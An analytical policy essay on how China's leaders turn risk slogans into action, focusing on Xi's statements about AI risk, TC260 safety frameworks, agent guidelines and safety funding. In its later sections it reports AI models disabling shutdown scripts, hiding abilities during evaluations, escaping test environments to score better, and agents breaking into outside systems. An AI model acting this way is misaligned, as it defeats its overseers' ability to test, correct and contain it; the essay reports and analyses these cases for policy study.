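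On 30 June 2026 the Politburo used both phrases again in a meeting on floods and drought, Xinhua reported. A week later a landslide in Gansu province killed 21 people, while storms killed 11 in Hubei and floods killed 6 in Guangxi, according to Global Times' *China mounts all-out disaster response amid extreme weather* (2026). By 20 July the authorities had ordered nationwide inspections for landslide risks, according to the headline of China Daily's *China orders nationwide geological hazard inspections after deadly landslides* (2026). On 26 July a flash flood at a scenic area in Gansu killed 25 people. Dong (2026) reported in *China to oversee probe into deadly flash flood in Gansu* that a national commission would oversee the investigation. In August the Party journal *Qiushi* published the April speech, soon after the year's strongest typhoon, FBC News noted.

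The overdue works are better evidence about prevention than these deaths, because one season's toll depends heavily on the weather, while construction progress doesn't depend on how much it rains in one summer. The deaths also don't show that the April instructions failed, since three months is too short to build flood defences. In 2025 disasters left 763 people dead or missing nationwide, according to ministry figures in GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Emergency Management releases the national natural disaster situation* (2026), but nobody knows how many would have died with less spending.

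### Conditions for follow-through

The three fields contain at least six separate efforts, and their results differ even when leaders used the same slogan for them.

| Effort | Number to check | Who had to act | Recent shock | Conflict with growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow banking | None published | Central regulators and financial firms | Years of rapid growth; 2015 stock market crash | Yes | Fell 16%, 2017–2019 |
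| Local debt | Official debt ceiling | The local governments that borrow | Gradual strain | Yes, strong | Cheaper and more visible, but still growing |
| Farmland | 1.8 billion *mu* | Provinces and counties | Net food imports from 2004 | Yes, especially for localities | Official area above the line; quality doubtful |
| Grain reserves | Yearly tasks | State grain company and reserves bureau | Same food worries | Little | Funded, but 2024 tasks unfinished |
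| Disaster response | Budgets | Emergency ministry and rescue force | Every year | Little | Spending up 8.85% a year, 2019–2023 |
| Flood works | Some deadlines | Several ministries and provinces | Every year | Some, over land and money | Many projects years late |

A measurable threshold probably helped protect farmland, since the centre could divide 120 million hectares among provinces and check the total. But shadow banking shrank without a published target, and the Hai dredging stalled despite having one. Local debt had a precise ceiling, which gave officials a reason to borrow in ways it did not cover. A threshold makes one kind of failure visible but may push officials towards failures that are harder to see, such as hidden loans or poor farmland.

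Recent shocks explain the timing of some decisions better than their results. The 2023 bonds followed floods, and the farmland line followed years of heavy losses and a turn to food imports. But China has floods every year, and the dredging is still unfinished. Shocks seem to release money for rescue and rebuilding, which the public can see immediately, while a reservoir brings its builders little credit until a flood comes.

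Leaders have also acted when preventing risk conflicted with growth. They curbed shadow banking although this slowed credit, and protected farmland although this kept localities from selling land to developers. Conflict with growth may matter more for how long they persist, as the delay for asset managers in 2020 suggests. Local debt is consistent with this, since the centre kept approving new bonds for investment. By contrast, the 2023 disaster bonds paid for construction when the economy was weak, so leaders did not have to choose between safety and growth. Grain reserves also conflicted little with growth, yet the agencies still missed their 2024 tasks.

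An owner matters most when it controls the people who must change their behaviour. Financial regulators can fine a bank or close a lending platform, and the emergency ministry can send its own rescuers. The Ministry of Finance can forbid hidden debt, but it relies on local governments to obey, and they are short of money. Farmland is a mixed case because the centre needed counties to comply, but could spot a new factory on a wheat field more easily than poor soil. This explanation fits more of the six efforts than the other three explanations do, but it fits two of them badly. The state controlled the grain company that fell short, and any inspector can see whether a stretch of river has been dredged.

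At most, these cases suggest that action was most likely where central officials could do the job themselves or easily check that others had done it, and where someone faced consequences for failing. But this pattern was found after the results were known, and with four possible explanations and only six efforts, some combination was almost bound to fit.

The three fields chosen here also cannot show how often slogans succeed. They are well documented partly because the leadership cared about them, so they probably show more follow-through than a random set of slogans would. Adding another prominent field, such as pandemic control, would make this bias worse. In that field, leaders backed worst-case language with a mobilization, though The Diplomat's *China mobilization campaign* calls it effective only briefly. The cases also cannot show that slogans caused the action. The first farmland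 rules and the fall in shadow banking both began before the slogans, which suggests that leaders sometimes put into words a decision they have already made.

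## What China's leaders have said about AI risk

Xi has spoken at length about AI only a few times, so readers can compare his statements about its risks phrase by phrase. The main texts are his remarks at Politburo study sessions in October 2018, April 2025 and January 2026, and his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

A professor who lectured at a 2013 study session spent more than three months preparing, and there can be three dress rehearsals, according to an anonymous author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The author thinks the sessions usually settle and broadcast views that the leader already holds. Xinhua's readouts are only summaries, so they may leave out phrases Xi used.

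### One sentence in 2018

At the session on 31 October 2018, Gao Wen of Peking University lectured, and Xi then spoke mostly about development. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project that follows Chinese technology policy, shows that he raised risk near the end, in a paragraph that began with people's livelihoods. Xi told officials to strengthen "the analysis and prevention of potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). He also wanted research on legal, ethical and social issues.

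He did not say what the risks were, and none of the three adjectives is precise. The first, *anquan*, can mean safe or secure. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS later pointed out that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

Party writers kept using the sentence for years. In June 2026 People's Daily ran an essay on AI and national security that still quoted it near the beginning, although Xi had since used stronger language.

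### "Unprecedented" risks in April 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, where Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave a lecture. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* prints the readout in Chinese and English. Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical standards, and to build a system for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The same sentence ended by calling for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, the three adjectives used in 2018.

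The Chinese text uses two different words where the English repeats "unprecedented". It describes the opportunities as never having existed before (前所未有) and the risks as never having been met before (前所未遇). CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, also loses the distinction. The difference is small, and the writer may simply have wanted to avoid repeating a word.

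Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session disagreed about how much had changed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and that safety had a whole paragraph when it usually gets a sentence or two in such documents. But they concluded that Xi had given existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction. Guidelines on AI ethics from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 had already mentioned similar mechanisms for monitoring and response.

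Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw a bigger change. He called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Wagner and Zhou were less sure, because the agencies that set standards already had detailed work plans.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little was new in the readout. It did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Toner thought the choice of Zheng as a lecturer also suggested that little was new, since his field was computer vision and pattern recognition. The ChinaTalk author drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the choice of lecturers. Both Zheng and Gao had spoken publicly about AI's dangers, and Gao had co-written a 2021 paper on the security risks of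 AGI. But their past statements and work don't show what they told the Politburo, and the readout doesn't report it.

The warning system looks less new in light of Xi's earlier remarks. In January 2019 he asked for faster work on an "early warning and monitoring system" for the security of science and technology, and named AI in the same sentence. The 2025 version added emergency response and was meant specifically for AI.

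Singer also suggested that Xi had borrowed the idea of AI as a "global public good" from a statement by an international group of scientists concerned about AI safety. The ChinaTalk author accepts that the scientists may have influenced Xi, but notes that Xi used the word "international" (国际), not "global" (全球). The author adds that Xi was describing the benefits of spreading AI, while the scientists meant that everyone gains when somebody makes AI safer. Because the Party holds that a small change of wording can change the meaning, it seems more likely that Xi used a similar phrase to make a different point than that he adopted the scientists' argument.

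### A wider warning in January 2026

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which depend on technologies still at an early stage. According to Arcesati, Xi warned the session about loss of control, but he was discussing future technologies in general. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech four months later, and People's Daily put it on its website for Party news.

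In June, Dangjian, a website that the Central Propaganda Department supervises, published a collection of Xi's remarks on future industries for party members to study. Its three passages from the January session are about seizing the high ground in technology, organising research and attracting patient investors. The only risk in them is "market risk". This emphasis is natural in a collection about developing industries, but a cadre who studied only these passages would not have learned that Xi had worried about control.

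### The Shanghai speech

In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, to an audience that included foreign guests. Xinhua published the full text the same day (Xi 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*), giving his title as president of China, not general secretary of the Party. In the speech he offers four opinions on what countries should do. They are not phrased as orders to cadres, though cadres could be expected to study them.

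Risk was the second of the four. Xi said that AI should be a tool people can trust, and asked countries to take its "inherent and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously. He again mentioned the monitoring, warning and response system from 2025. He also said countries should "build a firm safety bottom line" (筑牢安全底线), prevent misuse and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the same paragraph, he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security in AI or put their own security above that of others, presumably meaning the United States.

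Near the end he returned to the danger, saying that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures for "preventing loss of control" (防范失控).

| Wording about AI | October 2018 readout | April 2025 readout | July 2026 speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, reliable and controllable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | No | Yes | Yes |
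| Unprecedented risks | No | Yes | No |
| Inherent and derivative risks | No | No | Yes |
| Safety bottom line | No | No | Yes |
| Always under human control | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes |
| Bottom-line thinking | No | No | No |

The comparison shows what was new to these texts, but those ideas may not have been new to China. Wagner and Zhou wrote that by 2025, Chinese standards bodies and national security experts were increasingly discussing advanced risks, including existential ones.

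Xi also dropped or softened some wording. In Shanghai he used "unprecedented" only for the pace of innovation, and said that AI brought great opportunities and "governance challenges". In 2025 he had told officials to "build" the warning system, but in Shanghai he asked countries to "promote building" it. He had no authority over the other governments in the hall, so the weaker verb was a natural choice and need not mean that he cared less about the system.

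"Loss of control" is the most interesting addition because it describes a way for things to go wrong, while "controllable" describes how AI ought to be. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Arcesati wrote that this was Xi's first known use of the term about AI specifically. She thought it probably meant that AI systems might misbehave, and that "inherent" risks might refer to flaws in the design of models. But it wasn't clear to her that the leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to define human control more broadly, as keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI.

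Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, put more weight on where the passage appeared. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly in a list, but Xi had moved it up. He had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu called this "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and linked it to Chinese models approaching the technical frontier.

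The texts support Lu's claim about where risk appears. Risk took up one sentence near the end in 2018 and the second-to-last paragraph in 2025, and it was the second of four points in 2026. But it still came after innovation and growth, which were the subject of Xi's first point.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected the speech to lead to tighter regulation in China, most likely more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies could release. She also noted that Xi had reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. Her forecast about regulation may well be right, but it goes further than what Xi said. He addressed the passage about new laws and warning systems to all countries. When he turned to China's own rules, he said only that the country kept improving its laws, policies and ethical norms, and he didn't mention testing before release.

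### Bottom-line thinking and a safety bottom line

The two phrases share the Chinese word for bottom line, *dixian* (底线), and are easy to confuse in English. Bottom-line thinking (底线思维) is the habit of preparing for the worst case, which cadres are supposed to acquire. A safety bottom line (安全底线) is a minimum standard that nobody may breach.

For example, a ministry could set a safety bottom line for AI models that help run a power grid by requiring every model to pass certain tests before a grid company uses it. It could do this without considering the worst case. Bottom-line thinking would also require officials to ask what happens if a model passes the tests but fails anyway, and to keep engineers who can run the grid by hand.

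Xi did not use "bottom-line thinking" in Shanghai, and the phrase does not appear in Xinhua's readouts of the two sessions on AI. He came closest to applying it to AI in January 2019, at a session for senior officials on bottom-line thinking and major risks. In *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, CSIS's bilingual text of the official summary, he calls for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots. The formulation covers the whole speech, so it covers AI only in the same sense that it covers the other topics he discussed, including service robots, zombie companies and the housing market.

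At a meeting in May 2023, the Party's National Security Commission called for better "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", according to a Xinhua report cited in PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures*. According to the Chinese readout, the commission also told officials to uphold bottom-line thinking and extreme-scenario thinking in response to national security problems in general. The readout presents the two instructions as separate points and does not connect them.

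The formulation "bottom-line thinking" is harder to trace in English. In the Chinese State Council's English readout of the 2023 meeting, officials "must be prepared for worst-case and extreme scenarios". Beijing Review's *Safeguarding National Security* (2020) describes the 2019 session as one on "worst-case scenario thinking". Anyone who searched these texts for "bottom-line thinking" would miss the formulation. The same person might see "safety bottom line" in a translation of the Shanghai speech and wrongly conclude that Xi had applied the formulation to AI.

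The exact wording matters because cadres must repeat formulations word for word, and they have had years of instruction in what "bottom-line thinking" requires them to do. If Xi explicitly applied that phrase to AI, an official who wanted money to prepare for an unlikely AI disaster could cite him directly. The phrase "safety bottom line" gives that official less to cite, because a colleague could answer that a technical standard is enough.

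Xi had used the stronger phrase about natural disasters less than three months before the conference, so it was available to him. He may have left it out of the Shanghai speech because it is Party vocabulary and his audience was international, but that would not explain its absence from the April 2025 readout, which was written for officials at home. He may also have applied the phrase to AI itself in an unpublished speech. In the texts discussed here, he has applied bottom-line thinking to groups of risks that included AI, but only the looser phrase to AI itself.

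### How the words spread

State media began repeating the new phrases within hours. On the evening of the speech, Chongqing's official news portal posted a video with the headline that AI must always remain under human control. At 1.25 the next afternoon, People's Daily published a set of graphics about the speech on its news account. The armed forces' website had reposted them by 1.42, a study platform in Hunan by 1.51 and Hangzhou's city portal by 2.55, all without adding anything. The reposts show that the distribution system works quickly, but they don't show what the editors think of AI.

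On 19 July, Xinhua published the second in a series of commentaries on Xi's four points. In it, four reporters repeated the phrases about human control and the safety bottom line, then added their own examples: biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that show people only what they already like, and the misuse of personal data. They also listed laws and standards that China had adopted.

The reporters explained "inherent and derivative risks" as technological ethics, data security and systems of regulation. This gives little support to Arcesati's suggestion that "inherent" might mean flaws in a model's design, since a weak system of regulation is not a flaw in a model. But in another passage they wrote of preventing AI from going out of control and turning against human welfare, which is closer to the fear of a system that escapes its makers' control, though they did not describe how that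 might happen. The article is a signed commentary by reporters, which has less authority than an editorial, so it cannot settle what Xi meant.

State television's website, 央视网, built its essay *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) around Xi's metaphors, among them a wish for AI to be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. The essay, which Dangjian republished on 22 July, said that running steadily depends on "rules and bottom lines", and compared laws and ethical norms to reins. It left out the words about loss of control and human control.

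This looseness is a reason to doubt that "safety bottom line" has become a formulation in the strict sense. Xi used the phrase, which gives it authority, and Party media distributed it. But state television split it up within days, and Xinhua's reporters worked it into the metaphor by writing of a safety bottom line for "running steadily". Editors probably wouldn't change a phrase this freely if they thought its wording was fixed.

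The exact wording appeared in at least one other official document. According to Xinhua, the conference chair's statement also called for building a firm safety bottom line, alongside "agile governance" and different rules for different levels of risk. Officials must have prepared much of that statement in advance, so they may have drafted it together with the speech rather than in response to it.

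The same problem affects two documents that government departments issued around the time of the conference. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, notes that a plan from the National Development and Reform Commission promised scientific goods for developing countries. An initiative on AI agents from the Cyberspace Administration had a section on respecting different models of governance. Both documents fit themes in Xi's speech and added practical subjects he had not covered, but they are better evidence of coordination before the speech than of endorsement after it.

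The warning had weakened by 8 September, when People's Daily published an essay on Xi and future industries. The essay's main passage on AI quoted three of his remarks. One told localities to explore AI step by step, another demanded breakthroughs in basic theory, and the third, on regulation, used the image of a horse that is both fast and steady. The passage left out both the safety bottom line and the loss of control.

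An essay about industry is likely to favour the hopeful line, so it is weak evidence that the others are falling out of use. Essays on AI and national security would be a better test. One such essay still quoted the 2018 sentence in June 2026, before the Shanghai speech. If essays in that field still quote it in 2027, Xi's newer and more specific words will not have replaced it.

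## Rules, institutions and money behind the AI safety language

Chinese officials took many of their steps on AI safety before Xi made the statements that seem to call for them. In Shanghai in July 2026, for example, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. An advisory body to the science ministry had already asked for this in a 2021 code of ethics for AI. The body's chair was Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, an adviser to the State Council, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the code among China's non-mandatory guidance.

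Xi's warning about loss of control has a similar history. A national standards committee, TC260, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework every September, guided by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through the first two editions. In 2024 the committee said it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Xi used the words "preventing loss of control" ten months later.

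"Inherent and derivative risks" probably comes from the same source. In a state television interview, republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the first framework concentrated on inherent risks and risks in use, and that the second added derivative risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) defines inherent risks as flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, and derivative risks as effects on society, including a possible escape from human control. If Xi's speechwriters meant this, Arcesati was right to connect "inherent" with the design of models, and Xinhua's reporters explained the phrase loosely.

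The leadership did speak before TC260 in 2024. That July, a Central Committee plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety, and TC260 published its first framework two months later. According to *AI Policy in China*, the official study materials, which Xi helped to edit, put AI safety among public safety and national security issues. But the plenum did not specify which AI risks it meant, and TC260 may already have been drafting its framework.

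The Politburo's April 2025 session also came after related work had begun. In February the government had revised its national emergency plan, which Wagner and Zhou cited as an earlier mention of AI monitoring and response. Such a plan mainly sets out how government bodies should handle an emergency, so it is unlikely to make companies test their models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covers January to March that year, reported safety commitments by companies and plans for technical standards that included risks from the most advanced models.

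### What the binding rules cover

China has had binding AI rules for years. Carr (2026) argues in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* that Americans who call for regulation overlook them. The government has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and later added rules on deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also has a system for assessing services and registering them with the authorities.

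Regulators built much of this system to control information. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the main worry behind the 2022 rules was that algorithms could manipulate public opinion. The generative AI rules of July 2023 require providers to evaluate the safety of their services, but Singer and colleagues say these evaluations focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content.

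The 2023 rules also exempt research and development. Teng (2023) quotes Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, on how officials narrowed the draft to cover only programs available to the public. The exemption matters for loss of control because a model may first misbehave inside the company building it. In the 2026 framework, TC260 describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to score better. The 2023 rules would not have required a company to assess an unreleased model that did this, because the model was not part of a public service.

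Newer rules cover more kinds of harm. A 2026 regulation on AI companions requires age-specific modes and parental consent for children under 14, and bans virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* links such measures to worries about emotional dependence and manipulation, which earlier rules on content and data did not address well. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on who is liable when AI causes harm. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* gives deepfake impersonation, defamatory hallucinations and privacy breaches as examples.

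The Cybersecurity Law is more general. China revised it in October 2025, six months after the Politburo's session, and added an article on AI. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the government will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The timing makes the article one of the better candidates for a rule that followed from a statement by Xi. But it gives tasks to the government and, like the development-and-security clause in the Data Security Law, requires nothing specific of companies.

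### The framework after the Shanghai speech

TC260 published the third edition of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It had released the second edition at the same event on 15 September 2025, so a new one was due whether or not Xi gave a speech.

Xi's speech did affect the wording. TC260's fifth principle closely follows what he had said two months earlier about a warning system, a safety bottom line and human control. But its first principle refers to "strictly guarding" (严守) the bottom line rather than building it, so the drafters evidently did not think they had to copy his whole phrase.

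The safety framework called AI innovation and development the "first priority", the Party's usual label for development. A company could therefore quote the framework to resist a costly test.

Besides models that escape from tests, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working and others that hid their abilities when they recognised an evaluation. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of this process. It also proposes research into principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. The same catalogue includes the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips and software, so American chip policy counts as a safety risk alongside hallucinations and rogue agents.

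Some of this may be a response to events more than to the speech. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for this. According to Sina Finance (2026), Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said in November that a Chinese model had recently helped to handle an international security incident, apparently this one, and that no country could solve the problem of AI safety alone.

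The framework is not binding. Wen, the scholar interviewed on television, called it guidance but said regulators could use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. This gives it some force, since a company that ignored the advice would find it harder to defend itself after an accident. TC260's first edition had already divided responsibility for safety among developers, service providers and users (English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2025).

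Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, on the second edition, argued that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. If so, the frameworks are partly a substitute for regulation. They could also be an early stage of it, because technical staff can use guidance to work out what a later rule should require. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) treated the second edition as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. That edition showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's usual concern about information.

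### Agents and the missing AI law

In May 2026, two months before the Shanghai speech, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as booking travel or changing software, with little supervision. Under the guidelines, as The Straits Times describes them, developers should become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The listed risks include "operational loss of control" and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from.

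These guidelines are the closest thing in the record to a rule about loss of control, but their main purpose was to spread the technology. Geopolitechs calls them part of the "AI Plus" strategy to use AI throughout the economy, and lists manufacturing, healthcare, courts and public security among the fields they cover. An agency that followed the guidelines closely would probably start using many more AI agents and try to control them better.

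More detailed standards may come. A major standards body has published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China.

| Date | Measure | Is it binding? | Main harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Generative AI rules | Yes, for public services | Political content |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | No | Broad; includes loss of control |
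| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Mainly guides government | AI emergencies |
| **April 2025** | **Xi at the Politburo session** | | |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | No | Adds a sudden leap in AI ability |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law, AI article | Sets tasks for government | None singled out |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on agents | Policy guidance | Data poisoning, system flaws, loss of control |
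| 13 July 2026 | Work starts on a safety benchmark | No duty announced | Data leaks, false output, jailbreaks |
| **17 July 2026** | **Xi's Shanghai speech** | | |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | No | Adds self-improvement; more on agents |

A national AI law could turn some of this advice into duties. Officials have promised several times to speed it up, starting before Xi's speech. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would accelerate research on AI legislation that year. On 5 July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported the same intention. Two weeks after the speech, a spokesman for the planning agency promised to speed up the AI Law, according to IT Home (2026). In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting, in words similar to the justice minister's, that China was accelerating research into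 broader AI legislation.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng again promised a law, this time a "foundational, comprehensive" one. The next day Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Legal scholars, including groups at Nanjing University and Zhejiang University, have written their own drafts, but officials need not adopt them. The five promises concerned the same plan, so the later ones were not new signs of progress.

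In a more specific part of the briefing, Wang said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). If the law makes disclosure compulsory and penalizes failure to disclose, China will have a binding rule that could apply to loss of control. Wang also promised transition periods to make compliance easier, and sandboxes, which let companies in a particular industry experiment under supervision.

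### A safety institute without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in Paris in February 2025, two months before the Politburo's session. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023. Its Chinese name, which translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, puts development before safety.

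The China AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. As of June 2025, it did not appear set up to test advanced models, unlike the British and American institutes. It had no formal secretariat, and the telephone number and address it gave were at Tsinghua. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, though the exact relationship was unclear. Figures for its staff and budget are not readily available.

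The coalition could still matter through its members. Several of them run their own tests on models, mostly for output the government dislikes but sometimes for dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. These tests are among the few signs of practical work on weapons risks, although Singer and colleagues say their quality is sometimes unclear. Some of the people behind the association are also worried. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua, told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about machines far more powerful than themselves.

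Singer and colleagues doubt that the government shares this motive as strongly. They think it backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. One member, a centre for industrial development with little background in AI, may be there to argue for growth. The structure also means that the government has not had to choose one institution and give it power over companies.

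A second project is closer to actual testing. On 13 July 2026, four days before Xi's speech, a research centre under the industry ministry announced that it was building a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark would cover 31 risks. The centre planned to judge models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, using automated attacks and human checks.

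The centre was still recruiting companies and experts to help, so the benchmark was only a plan. Chen's report mentions hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks", in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. It does not mention weapons or loss of control, though either could be among the 31 risks.

### Money and the marks of a campaign

Funding for AI promotion is easier to document than funding for AI safety. Caixin headlines from October 2026 report that a 60 billion yuan national AI fund had invested in its first projects, and that state lenders had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy finance in the digital economy, AI and other fields. The second sum is not all for AI, and much of the money in both is meant to earn a return. No comparable figure for safety research or testing has turned up, so spending on promotion and safety cannot be compared.

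Some safety work gets public money, since state laboratories and universities employ people to do it. The cost may be hidden in their general budgets, and companies pay for their own tests. Grain stockpiling has its own line in the central budget, but AI safety has no separate figure, which makes the slogan harder to check.

AI Plus has several marks of a campaign. The State Council's opinions of August 2025 set numerical targets with deadlines, calling for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2026 the State Council called for faster adoption of AI programming tools, which Trivium China (2026) read as a nudge to state-owned firms. Securities Times (2026) reported that on 3 November the planning agency said it would carry out detailed plans for key industries. Local governments offer AI companies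 funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

The leadership has also had to restrain local enthusiasm for AI, as leaders of campaigns often do. Guidelines in October 2026 warned against blind investment, a year after Xi complained that every province proposed the same AI projects. County leaders have not shown enough enthusiasm for AI safety to need a similar warning.

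AI Plus lacks other features of a campaign and has shown no sign of anything as disruptive as the poverty campaign, which used signed pledges and work teams. It looks more like an industrial policy with targets, plans and money, which local officials pursue eagerly because they expect rewards.

AI safety has less of this machinery. The officials who work on it are spread across the CAC, the industry ministry, the planning agency, the market regulator and the Ministry of State Security, and none of them is clearly responsible for preventing a loss of control. No AI safety target is known to count in a cadre's appraisal. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for quickly setting up a comprehensive system of AI risk control, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Xi had told officials seventeen months earlier to build a monitoring,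 warning and response system, so Chen evidently thought there was a lot left to do.

The number of AI standards is a poor measure of how much China spends on AI safety. The government had produced nearly 200 important AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of those 78 concern applications such as smart cities and manufacturing, and are meant to help AI spread. The other 29 cover subjects that include security and trustworthiness. China and several other countries have also drafted an international guideline on generative AI, aimed at deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

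### Penalties, drills and delays

The AI penalties on record are for ordinary offences. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the CAC punished the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking labelling rules. Labels help people recognise fakes, so these penalties target deception and perhaps fraud. The South China Morning Post reported that prosecutors also charged 4,739 people in one year over data-security breaches "in fields such as artificial intelligence and e-commerce", but the total does not separate AI cases from e-commerce cases.

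None of the reports cited here describes a drill for an AI emergency, a penalty for weak protection against loss of control, or a Chinese model that regulators held back because it was dangerous. Such penalties and delays might go unpublicized, because a company whose registration is delayed has little reason to advertise it. A drill involving many agencies would be harder to keep quiet, but one inside a single ministry could also go unreported.

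The worst cases officials have named therefore appear mostly in documents. TC260 has described AI that copies itself and seeks power, and cyberattacks that spread widely without warning. On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an AI "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slowing down, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Three days later Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while China's short account of the meeting gave little more detail.

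In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute, a government laboratory, detected the behaviour, and TC260 described behaviour of this kind a month later. The Straits Times does not report any action by Chinese regulators in response.

The post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that China would gain from binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Preventing a global catastrophe would protect China's people and rulers too, and binding rules would make its appeals for international cooperation more credible. California's penalties reach only about a million dollars, which is little for a large company. Such a law would have more effect by requiring companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk, since Chinese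 companies can still choose whether to do so.

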